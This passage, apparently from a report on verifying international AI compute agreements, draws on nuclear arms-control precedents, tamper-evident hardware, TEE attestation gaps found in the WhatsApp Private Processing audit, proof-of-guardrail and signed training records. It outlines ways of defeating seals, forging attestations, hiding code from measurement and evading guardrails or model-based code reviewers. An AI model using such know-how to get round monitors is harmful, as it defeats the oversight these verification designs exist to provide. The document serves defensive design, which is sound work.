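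The design also had to prevent a rigged device from working correctly in tests and then giving false results on the real measurement. In open mode, inspectors could see all the raw data from harmless samples, and in secure mode they got only the yes or no. The security parts and the measuring parts were connected only through the power supply, so the measuring parts received no signal about which mode was on. A rigged device could still have recognized the test samples, because inspectors could use only unclassified ones, which were unlike the items in store. Langner and colleagues proposed a simulator that imitates a detector's output, so that inspectors could test the system without relying on the host's samples.

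American engineers demonstrated one prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and a second, which tested six attributes, a year later. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, which hid the diagnostic information, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way connection to assure the inspector that the host was not using it to interfere.

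The group also had to decide how many items to check. According to Shea, it assumed that losing about 1% of the monitored stock could matter strategically. In a large stock with 1% of the items missing, checking only 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item.

By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model verification agreement, but the new Bush and Putin administrations had little interest in it, and the project ended in 2002. Its working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That seems generous, because the group had not resolved how to authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the host states might need 18 months to review it. The group preferred to have the states build several copies, so that the IAEA could take a sample away to examine and seal the rest. The group also had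 not settled what would happen after a failed measurement, or what the failure would mean for the other items in storage.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first on this subject between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. To avoid passing on secrets, they used fictional countries in their exercises. In the first two, held in Norway, they reversed their real roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector. The UK government (2010) reported that the second exercise, in June 2009, was the first field test of two information barriers the countries had designed together.

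The fullest account is *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper the two countries wrote for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then they had a portable, battery-powered instrument, made of ordinary commercial electronics, that tested only whether the share of plutonium-239 was above an agreed level. They tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. They also wrote its software twice, in a high-level language and in low-level code close to what the processor executes, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. They still called the instrument a research tool and said it would be difficult to use in the field.

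In a December 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegian inspectors visited the invented state of Torland. The host would not provide building plans or say how the warhead containers were constructed, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work on the containers or whether the host could "spoof" the radiation detector. They left with no inspection strategy and an incomplete idea of what the building was for. Fire and explosives rules hindered them more than they had expected, and the host's vague wording caused further misunderstandings.

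A device that works in the laboratory can prove little in a building that the inspector does not understand. A data centre would pose the same difficulty, because a monitoring device on a network cable is useful only if the inspector knows where the other cables go.

Norway and the United Kingdom also separate trust from confidence. An inspector may come to like and believe the host's staff without being any better able to catch them cheating, and may mistake that trust for confidence. A US–UK dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that confidence could be easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

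### Where the object came from

Even with a perfect information barrier, the inspector would learn only about the object being measured. A green light would mean that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium. The plutonium might have come from a dismantled warhead, or the host might have taken it from a storeroom and kept the warhead. Participants at a 2011 workshop in London used the term "initialisation problem" for the general difficulty of being sure that an item entering the system is what the host claims it is.

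A chain of custody, an unbroken record of where an object has been and who had access to it, connects the object to its origin. Inspectors maintain this record with tags, seals, cameras and checks at doors. A chip needs one too, because an attestation report doesn't show whether someone has opened the server or whether the accelerator passed through a workshop on its way from the factory.

Seals are the cheapest part of a verification system, and their record is poor. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, explains that a seal, unlike a lock, does not keep anyone out; it only records that someone got in. To defeat it, an intruder has to open the container and leave a seal that still looks untouched. In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, researchers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, defeated all 79 kinds they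 examined with quick, low-tech methods, although some were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The laboratory's account of the tests gives times from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than one second to the time needed to defeat it.

In the experience of Johnston's team, simple and cheap changes nearly always make a seal much better at detecting tampering, and how well it works depends heavily on how people buy, store, install and inspect it. Johnston dislikes the word "tamper-proof", which NVIDIA's press release uses for its newest rack, because nobody can prove that something is tamper-proof.

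Johnston also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret showing that nobody has opened the container and erases it when someone does. To hide the break-in, an intruder would have to recreate the erased secret. This avoids the main weakness of ordinary seals, which have to store the sign of a break-in until the inspector arrives, giving the intruder time to hide it. The more ambitious designs for AI hardware use much the same idea as Johnston's seal.

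### Equipment proposed for AI

Four kinds of equipment come up repeatedly in proposals for verifying AI agreements. They can be combined, and some depend on each other.

| Equipment | What both sides would have to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial TEEs | The chip makers, their governments, and whoever has physical access | On sale now; versions fit for treaties need research |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | The enclosure, the added processor and its supply chain | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into new accelerators |
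| Jointly run data centre | Its hardware, and the hashes that the audited site supplies | A few years of serious effort |
| Open chip designs | That the factory built what the published design shows | Some designs exist; joint oversight of production does not |

#### Commercial TEEs

Commercial TEEs have the advantage of already being in data centres. However, Petrie and Aarne (2025) warned in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that TEE-based records were probably not secure against a sophisticated party with unrestricted physical access, and TEE.fail exposed this weakness a few months later. They thought the records might be good enough for domestic regulation, since a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break them. Between states, they saw TEEs as a stopgap, to be backed up by tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for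 cheating.

Better engineering by the same firms may not be enough. In a companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that commercial chip makers rush products out to stay ahead of competitors, design for lower stakes than a treaty's, and sell to customers who can't judge a chip's security. Each maker's security features are also tied into its proprietary systems, so a government could not easily require other makers to copy them.

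#### A guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would add a guarantee processor to an accelerator and put both chips in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small chip that monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. If the rule is a limit on operations, the processor counts them and signs a certificate showing whether the run stayed below the limit. The code and data never leave the site, so the processor acts as what arms-control specialists call an information barrier.

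In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the only path for data entering or leaving the accelerator, so it can monitor the traffic directly and nobody has to rely on the accelerator's own reports. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card could do this, perhaps without the accelerator maker's help. The card would encrypt the traffic so that only approved devices could read the data. They roughly estimate that encrypting all the fast traffic between NVIDIA H100s would use about 3% of the chips' computing power. They suggest that developers would normally tolerate an extra 1–2% on total cost, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and perhaps 20% with strong political backing.

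The enclosure is harder. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody broke in, while a tamper-responsive one detects the break-in and erases its keys or permanently disables the accelerator. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, so air or coolant must cross the boundary. Enclosing a whole rack would be quicker to design than enclosing each chip, but a larger enclosure is more likely to contain a part that breaks, and opening it for repairs weakens the guarantee. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the top rating under the US standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

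For hardware built into new accelerators, they allow one to four years from when a chip maker starts work to add it to all the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work. If a chip maker started in January 2027, the new chips would take over between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting would be faster, but a part added later is easier to separate from the accelerator and needs a more closely guarded supply chain. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre building. In April 2026, Ansari still listed FlexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development.

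#### A jointly run data centre

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that the parties build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre together, so that they need to establish trust in one small place instead of everywhere. While the audited company trains its model, its own data centre produces hashes of the code, data and settings. The company later sends the files to the neutral site under encryption. The site recomputes the hashes to confirm that these are the same files, runs the agreed checks, and releases only the results. The verifier can keep its tests secret from the company.

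This suits the certification problem because neither side sees the other's files. It also makes the most thorough inspection affordable, since only one modest facility has to meet the highest standard. But the hashes still come from the company's own machines. Harack and colleagues would produce them either with commercial TEEs, which have the weaknesses described above, or with new monitoring hardware on the network. They assume that both sides inspect all the hardware first and watch it continuously afterwards. They estimate that the monitoring hardware could take as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new mechanisms on the accelerators themselves. The neutral site would also hold everyone's secrets in one building, so its location would be politically sensitive and intelligence services would want to get in.

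#### Open chip designs

An open design lets each side examine the plans. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open projects for security chips, are the usual examples. But such a design can still contain a subtle flaw that someone planted on purpose. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the National Security Agency weakened two US encryption standards. They propose that rival states design the parts together and justify each choice to one another, as Britain and Norway did on a small scale.

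A manufactured chip may also differ from its design. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The workable answer, similar to the one the Trilateral group reached, is to make many copies and take some apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random one in every thousand devices. That gives a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them, over 99% if there are 5,000, and 1% if there are only ten.

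Guarantee processors suit this approach better than accelerators because they can be small and simple enough for both sides to make on older production lines. If joint design fails, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. Neither bloc could cheat through its own processor, but either could sabotage the other's computing by causing a mismatch. Both would also need to trust the enclosure around the hardware that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

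### Tamper evidence against a determined state

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls for enclosures that would withstand even state-level adversaries, because the hardware would enforce the rules itself, without inspectors or later punishment. That matters most if a single violation could do irreversible damage. The team was building a prototype for under $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to withstand such adversaries.

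The following year, Petrie and Aarne argued that tamper-evident equipment is enough for checking past work, provided nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. They argued that promises about future use need an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it, because otherwise a state could break the seals and carry on. Ansari also favours tamper evidence, on the model of IAEA inspections. According to Ansari, commercial firms mostly attack software and firmware, and well-funded private groups can manage selective physical attacks. States can take a chip apart in a laboratory, but doing so thousands of times would be implausibly expensive.

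The numbers support this for large totals. Suppose the declaration for model M came with trustworthy operation counters, and the company had used 10²⁵ operations but wanted the counters to show 8×10²⁴. Even if each altered counter registered nothing, the company would have to tamper with a fifth of them, or 2,000 devices. An inspector who examined 20 devices at random and always recognised tampering would have a 99% chance of catching it. The seal tests suggest that inspectors would miss much of the tampering, but even if they recognised it only one time in ten, examining 150 devices would give them a 95% chance of catching it.

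Seals alone would not deter the company much. At the Los Alamos average of four minutes each, one person could defeat 2,000 seals in about 133 hours. Tamper-evident seals therefore need to be combined with cameras, guards, surprise visits and an inspector who has the right to choose which machines to open.

The argument for inspecting a sample of devices fails when compromising one device is enough. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief who wants to take a powerful model out of the protected system may need to break into only one enclosure. An inspector who examined 150 of 10,000 devices would have a 1.5% chance of finding that one, even if the inspection detected all tampering. The stricter 2024 standard is the right one in this case, but no public evidence shows that anyone can meet it.

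Neither standard addresses what Ansari considers the most serious threat from states, a backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging. Every chip in the production run would have the backdoor, and its enclosure would be intact. Only control over the design and the factory helps, which is an argument for jointly made parts, however good the seals are.

Control of that kind takes time to set up. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The total, five and a half to eight years, is close to Petrie and Aarne's upper figure. Governments can demand such changes now because very few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this may stop being true on about the same timescale.

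## Checking what software ran

If the processor keys are safe, either because nobody has attacked the company's servers or because better hardware has replaced those servers, the regulator can believe the measurements in the 1,250 processor reports. It still has to find out which program those measurements correspond to, and whether that program did what the company declared.

### Matching a measurement to a reference value

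Comparing a measurement with a reference value is easy, since it only means checking whether two 48-byte strings are equal. Getting a useful reference value is harder. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine usually prepares the software itself, so it can compute the expected measurement in advance. The regulator did not prepare the software that trained model M. If it gets the reference value from the company and the reports match, it learns that the company ran the file it named, but nothing about what is in the file.

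A regulator could require the company to file its reference value, along with the software, before training starts, so that inspectors could study the program while there is still time to object. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a similar option that lets the owner of a virtual machine commit to an expected measurement before launch.

The verifier can compare the launch measurement directly. The four later registers take more work because each holds only the final result of a chain of hashes. The virtual machine keeps an event log that lists everything it loaded, with a hash of each item. The verifier starts from the register's initial value, repeats the hardware's calculation for each hash in the log, and checks that the result matches the value in the signed report. Deleting or changing an entry would change the result, so the log needs no signature of its own.

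The security company CENSUS tried this on Google's cloud and described the results in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Its engineers built a virtual machine from a public version of Linux and predicted what the registers should contain. One register matched their prediction exactly. They did not try to predict another, which is harder because its value varies more. They could reproduce the launch measurement with a tool from Google, although part of the firmware's source code was not public.

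A matching hash establishes which program loaded. Gloria Z points out that a user who knows a service runs its code unaltered still has to work out whether that code guarantees privacy or guarantees that the service keeps all their data. A mismatch is even less informative, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash as much as removing a limit on training.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

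Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. Inspectors read the source, but the hardware hashes the binary. To check that the binary came from that source, the inspectors can compile the source themselves and see whether the result has the same hash.

Rebuilding a program from its source code often produces a different file, even when nobody has tampered with the program, because build tools can write dates, file paths and other local details into the binary. A reproducible build fixes the version of every tool and library, so that anyone who follows the instructions gets an identical file.

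CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs the report, from Intel's published build instructions and got the same measurement as Intel's official version. It could not do the same for the TDX Module, the program that enforces the isolation, because Intel offered no way to rebuild it when CENSUS ran the study in April 2025. CENSUS therefore had to trust Intel about what that program does.

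Accelerators are worse in this respect. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA has published the source of some components, including part of the driver, but most of the software behind its confidential mode is closed. A regulator can check the firmware's hashes against NVIDIA's reference values but cannot inspect the code that was hashed.

When a build is not reproducible, verifiers often rely instead on a trusted builder, a service such as GitHub Actions that compiles the source and signs a statement linking it to the binary. They then depend on the builder's honesty and security.

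Somebody also has to read and understand the source code. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in most data centres, has tens of millions of lines. Companies that design private AI services try to strip the virtual machine down to a kernel, a start-up program and the application so that inspectors have less to read.

### Settings and code outside the measurement

Suppose the regulator's engineers have read the company's training program, rebuilt it and got the expected hash. The program still needs settings, such as the size of the model, the data to read and the number of training steps. Developers usually keep these in a separate file so they can start a new run without rebuilding the program. If the measurement leaves out that file, the 1,250 reports will be the same whether the run stops after nine days, with about 8×10²⁴ operations, or after twelve, with slightly more than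 10²⁵.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes several other ways for code to escape measurement. For example, the host can add memory after launch, and the attestation report does not reflect what that memory contains. The usual remedy is for each stage to check the next, as in measured boot, but this chain often ends at the kernel and so misses the program the customer cares about, which runs on top of it.

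ANSSI judged in October 2025 that nobody could verify every step on the confidential virtual machines cloud companies were then selling, partly because customers could not review the providers' firmware. It thought customers with their own hardware could already do so, given enough expertise. The invented company is therefore easier to audit than one that rents its servers, since it could build a fully measured system without a cloud provider's help.

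Newer designs try to measure more of the software. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for running many packaged applications on confidential virtual machines, where a single signed measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the rest of the operating system and the application.

### What an accelerator's report covers

The 64 measurement records in an NVIDIA accelerator's report all concern the chip's firmware and configuration. According to CENSUS, they include the start-up firmware stored on the card, the state of the fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads into the chip.

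The accelerator's report contains no hash of the training program, the settings, the data or the weights. It gives the driver's version but does not establish that the driver is sound. The driver runs on the server's main processor, inside the virtual machine, so only the processor's report can cover it. CENSUS warns that a tampered driver could interfere with the encryption between the processor and the accelerator.

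The company's 10,000 accelerator reports would therefore be the same whether the accelerators had trained model M, run a chatbot or done nothing. Only the 1,250 processor reports contain hardware evidence about the training software, and those are the reports that the TEE.fail attack can forge.

On newer systems, verifiers check both kinds of report together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an accelerator that releases its encryption keys only after the attestation succeeds. This ties the accelerator to a particular virtual machine, but the regulator learns about the training program only if the processor has measured it.

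### Changes after launch

Even a complete launch measurement describes the machine only as it was just before its software started to run. Gloria Z notes that a program may be present but never run, and that an intruder who takes over the kernel can later replace programs, libraries or settings. ANSSI adds that researchers have used unexpected interrupts to change the behaviour of running confidential virtual machines. These attacks required control of the host's software and would not have changed the launch measurement.

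In an audit, the virtual machine may contain a program the regulator has approved, such as one that stops training at a limit. The company then has a motive to attack its own machine.

Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, deals with part of the problem by measuring a small program that runs first. This program enforces a settings file that the measurement also covers, fetches the accelerators' reports, and adds the results to the signed report. Designers of such services also leave out remote login and command shells, which an intruder could use to change the system.

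Those restrictions would be harder to accept in a nine-day training run. Hardware fails in large clusters, and engineers may need to log in, find the fault and restart from a saved copy of the model, sometimes with different settings. Each restart of a virtual machine produces a new launch measurement, so the regulator should expect several sets of reports for one run and ask the company to explain any differences.

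### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

The most detailed public evidence on these gaps comes from a service that runs AI models rather than training them. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, which makes it difficult to offer AI summaries of conversations. Meta's Private Processing system sends the messages to confidential virtual machines with AMD processors, some with NVIDIA H100 accelerators as well. The user's phone acts as the verifier and connects only if it gets a valid attestation report and proof that the measurement is in a public log, which the internet company Cloudflare monitors and signs.

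Meta wrote the software and hosts the machines, so users who may not trust Meta have to rely on attestation. The regulator in the invented case is in much the same position.

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, describe the results of 12 engineer-weeks of work in February 2025. They had the source code, Meta's documents and access to working machines, and they assumed that attackers were Meta insiders who could reach the servers. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware.

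They found 28 problems and rated eight high severity. Of those eight, they rated six as medium difficulty to exploit and two as high difficulty.

| Gap | What the phone could have accepted | What Meta changed |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that load after the measurement | The expected measurement, with an insider's code running inside | Software accepts only a fixed set of settings, with strict limits on their values |
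| Hardware descriptions from the host, outside the measurement | The expected measurement, with the host able to reach protected memory | New bootloader checks the descriptions against a hash in the measurement |
| No fresh random number in the report | An old report from a machine that an attacker had once broken into | Every report includes a number from the phone |
| Firmware version taken on trust | Old, vulnerable firmware with a false version number | Phone compares the version with AMD's signed certificate |
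| No link between the report and Meta's own chips | A report from a genuine AMD chip somewhere else | Meta lists its chips in a public log (partly resolved) |
| No way for outsiders to rebuild the software | A program with a hidden backdoor | Automated, recorded builds and more open-source parts (partly resolved) |
| No check on which log an entry came from | An entry in a test log that nobody monitored | Phone accepts only trusted logs |
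| No check of the accelerator's report | A service running on an unverified accelerator | Virtual machine checks the accelerator before the service starts |

The settings file and the hardware descriptions are the clearest cases of an incomplete measurement. To fix this, Meta added the hardware descriptions to the measurement, so any change to them now shows up in the report. The settings are still not measured, but the software now treats them as potentially malicious and rejects anything unusual.

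Reading the code would not have been enough to find every problem. When the auditors altered a file that the virtual machine was supposed to check, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed this too. It did not change how it computes the hash for model weights and prompts. That hash leaves out file names, so an insider could rename files without changing it. Meta replied that these files cannot run code and that its internal controls make the attack harder.

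By the final review, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That slightly overstates the fixes, because two of the eight high-severity problems were only partly resolved. Those two would also most concern an outside verifier, since they affect whether anyone outside Meta can confirm that the chips are Meta's and rebuild the software.

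The audit found all this with the developer's full cooperation. A company with something to hide would not volunteer its source code, so a regulator would need the legal power to demand it. Hess and colleagues also recommended follow-up reviews as the software changed. Checking a single training run would be easier, because the regulator could require the company to keep the same software throughout.

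### Proof that a guardrail ran

Even with a complete measurement of a well-understood program, the regulator may not know whether the outcome was good. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows this clearly. It is for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, and the guardrails that check what they do or write. A developer might advertise a guardrail and then not use it, and users would have no way to find out.

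In one design, a public program containing a guardrail runs inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and everything it receives or produces passes through the public program. For each answer, the hardware signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer. A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and check the signature without seeing the agent.

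To simulate deception, Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code ten times, and the attestation document and the answer 100 times each. The system caught every change. Running inside the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and generating each attestation took another tenth of a second. Their server cost about 18 times as much per hour as the small one that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the whole system had to fit in protected memory.

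However, one of the guardrails they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a standard set of examples, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. The attestation would be equally valid for the unsafe content that got through. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

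The same problem would arise if a regulator required developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data. Attestation could show that a developer ran the approved filter, but not that the filter found the material. A limit on operations is easier to enforce with attestation, because a correct count shows whether the developer stayed within the limit, whereas a filter only estimates what is dangerous.

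### Inspecting code that the company wants to keep secret

A lab's training code may contain methods that competitors would pay for and that a foreign inspector could take back to their own country. The lab therefore has good reason to refuse to publish the code, but then outsiders cannot rebuild the software from it.

A developer can publish the part of its software that enforces the rules and keep the rest private. Meta planned to release its virtual machine images to researchers, while showing model weights and other private files only to reviewers under non-disclosure agreements. This works only if the private files cannot act as programs. Hess and colleagues found that Meta stored its weights in a format that can carry executable code, and Meta then switched to software that does not load that format. Jin and colleagues likewise suggest restricting the developer's private agent to text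 that cannot run as code.

This is hard to apply to training because the training code is what the company most wants to hide. If a public operation counter shares a virtual machine with secret training code, that code may be able to tamper with it. AMD's processors may offer a solution because they support several privilege levels inside one virtual machine. Hess and colleagues recommended using the highest level for a component that measures the software loaded at lower levels. A public counter might be able to run there too, but it would still need a trustworthy source of information about the accelerators' work, which the proposed guarantee processors would provide.

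Another option is to have a third party read the code. Hess and colleagues suggested this for when Meta could not promptly publish a new version. An independent reviewer would examine the changes and publicly vouch for them. The regulator would then depend on a reviewer paid by the company. Rival states would have trouble agreeing on a reviewer, which is part of the appeal of a jointly run data centre.

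Gloria Z suggests in passing that combining trustworthy hardware with language models might solve many trust problems. For instance, a model could read the secret code inside a sealed machine and report only whether it follows the rules. Both sides would have to trust the model's judgement, and a company that could practise on the same model might learn to fool it, as with the guardrail. Gloria Z leaves open whether inspectors can judge software they can only partly see. Hiding the weights may do little harm, since they are just numbers the program multiplies, but hiding parts of the program could make its behaviour too hard to work out.

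Inspectors can use a transparency log without access to the source code. The company publishes the hash of every version it runs, so it cannot quietly show inspectors one program and run another. Cloudflare keeps such a log for WhatsApp, and it also covers hashes of the prompts, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a separate assessment of the service. The log depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Meta has not removed this weakness, but argues that an attacker would have to compromise two companies.

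Hess and colleagues call the standard that Meta aims for "eventual transparency". The standard allows malicious code to get into the service as long as someone is likely to discover it later. This is a reasonable deterrent for a messaging company that would lose users if it were caught. It is much less useful to a regulator trying to prevent a dangerous training run, because the company may already have the model by the time anyone finds the hidden code.

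## Linking the recorded run to a particular model

Suppose the regulator has read the company's training program, rebuilt it and matched it to the measurements in all 1,250 processor reports. The company then hands over a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and says it is model M. Nothing in the reports described so far connects the file to the run. The launch measurements were taken nine days before the final weights were produced, and the same program would have produced a different model from different data.

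The EU AI Act lets regulators ask the developer of a general-purpose model what data it trained on. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd et al., 2024) points out that developers currently answer without proof, and that nobody can check their answers by using the model. Publishing the code and data doesn't help much. An outsider would have to repeat the whole training run and might still end up with different weights, because the chips don't add numbers in exactly the same order each time, which changes the rounding errors.

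### Signing what went in and what came out

Property attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a record that a stated computation produced a stated result. For model M it would work roughly as follows:

1. The processor measures the training program, as in ordinary attestation.
2. The program, running inside the TEE, hashes the settings, the starting weights and the training data as it reads them.
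3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. It combines the hashes with the verifier's nonce and hands the result to the hardware, which puts it in the report's 64 free bytes and signs the report.

In symbols, the program computes

h = SHA-384(H_settings ‖ H_start ‖ H_data ‖ H_final ‖ nonce)

and h goes into the report. The company gives the regulator the individual hashes too. The regulator recomputes h, checks that the signed report contains it, and then hashes the file of weights and compares the answer with H_final. A match means that this program turned those inputs into this file, provided that the measurement covers the whole program and the program writes nothing else into the free bytes.

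Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built *Laminator*, the first system to do this for machine learning with a TEE. They wanted to make model cards trustworthy. A model card is a short document describing a model's training, accuracy and intended use, and readers normally have to trust the developer's claims. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, can measure a model's accuracy and sign the result, but developers can't send it confidential training data. With Laminator, the developer runs the measurement on its own machine and the TEE signs the result.

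A verifier can also link the signed records through their hashes. One record might show that a data set with hash d contains a certain proportion of women, a second that training on d produced a model with hash m, and a third that m reached a certain accuracy on a test. With all three, the verifier can connect the accuracy to the data without seeing the data or the model. The hardware cannot verify some facts, such as where the data was collected, so Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside bodies for those. The verifier therefore has to trust these bodies as well as the chip maker.

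Laminator runs the entire computation in SGX on a server's main processor. That worked for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but a company could not train a large language model that way.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the hardware. It convinces a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing the inputs, and it does not depend on a secret in a chip. But it is far too slow. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, that took 72 seconds for a single pass over about 262,000 records. Guo and colleagues estimate that the method increases the computing required by several orders of magnitude.

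#### Large models and large data sets

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), from a group that overlaps with Laminator's, extended the idea to language models. The system trains inside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU attached. Before signing the record, the virtual machine adds the GPU's own attestation report to it, so one signature covers both the virtual machine and the GPU.

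The training data was the harder problem. Training sets for language models can be larger than 800 gigabytes, too big for the TEE's protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk that the host controls. The host could swap files after a single hash at the start, so the program has to hash each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order.

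Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, whose value does not depend on order. In a simple version, the program hashes each record separately and adds the results together:

H({a, b, c}) = h(a) + h(b) + h(c) (modulo a very large number)

The sum does not depend on the order of the records, and the program can update it one record at a time. A record read twice counts twice. The regulator can compute the same sum over the declared data set and compare the two. Because the order also affects the final weights, the sum shows which data the model saw but is not enough to reproduce the run.

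Common operations took less than 11% longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues judge efficiency against ordinary confidential computing in the same environment, so this slowdown presumably adds to any caused by the TEE itself. Besides training, they define records for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory), evaluation and chat sessions. The chat records matter if the company offers model M only as an online service, because the regulator could use them to check that the model answering customers has the hash in the training record.

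They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break security protocols. It confirmed the guarantees under their threat model, which trusts Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and excludes physical swapping of accelerators and attacks on the wires to the memory. The TEE.fail attack tapped those wires. Someone with a key stolen that way could sign a record linking model M to any history.

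Their protocol also has no direct contact between the machine and the verifier. An initiator requests the computation, supplies the nonce, and later passes the evidence to the verifier. If a company audits itself for a regulator, the company would naturally be the initiator, and a nonce it chose proves nothing to the regulator about when the run took place. The regulator could fix this by supplying the nonce itself before training starts.

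#### A record for every step

Guo and colleagues worked on federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends the resulting model changes to a central party, which combines them. Any of the organisations might cheat, for instance by skipping the step that removes personal information.

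Guo and colleagues divide the work into steps. For each step, the hardware signs a record containing the hashes of the input, code and output. The output of one step is the input of the next, so the records form a graph that leads from the original data to the finished model. An auditor can follow the graph and see where a participant left out a step.

They also tried to reduce the damage from leaked secrets. Their steps run in what they call exclaves, which protect a computation from interference but do not try to hide it. Only the hardware holds the signing key, so an attacker who reads everything inside the exclave still can't sign a false record. This is a sensible response to the attacks of the past few years, most of which worked by reading secrets, but it does less against an attack like Battering RAM, which needed no stolen key.

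True exclaves need small changes to chip makers' private firmware, so Guo and colleagues built their prototype on existing AMD processors, using a software version of a security chip. They describe its guarantees as slightly weaker than those of true exclaves. The prototype would also be vulnerable to TEE.fail if it keeps its signing key inside the virtual machine. Training ran less than 12% slower than without protection, which would have added at most about 30 hours to the nine-day run.

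The signed graph is the closest existing design to what model M needs. In a cluster of 1,250 servers, each server usually holds only part of the model or the data and constantly exchanges results with the others. Each server's record therefore covers only its own share, and somebody has to show how the shares fit together. If every server signed every step of a 50,000-step run, the regulator would receive 62.5 million records. Signing every hundredth step would reduce that to 625,000, and the program could chain the hashes in between.

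A record like this would also help with the claim that the regulator cares about most. In place of a trustworthy operation counter, the regulator could use a common estimate of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights that the model uses for each piece of text, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. If the signed record showed a model with 100 billion such parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 8×10²⁴, in line with the declaration. This covers only the recorded run, and not failed attempts or experiments.

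### Re-running part of the training

A regulator who doubts the signatures could check some of the arithmetic itself. In 2021 Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and notes which data it used in between. This record is often called a training transcript. The verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the saved weights at the start of each one, repeats the training steps, and compares its own result W′ with the weights that the developer saved at the end, W:

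‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for differences in rounding. No chip maker has to be honest for this to work, because the verifier uses its own computers.

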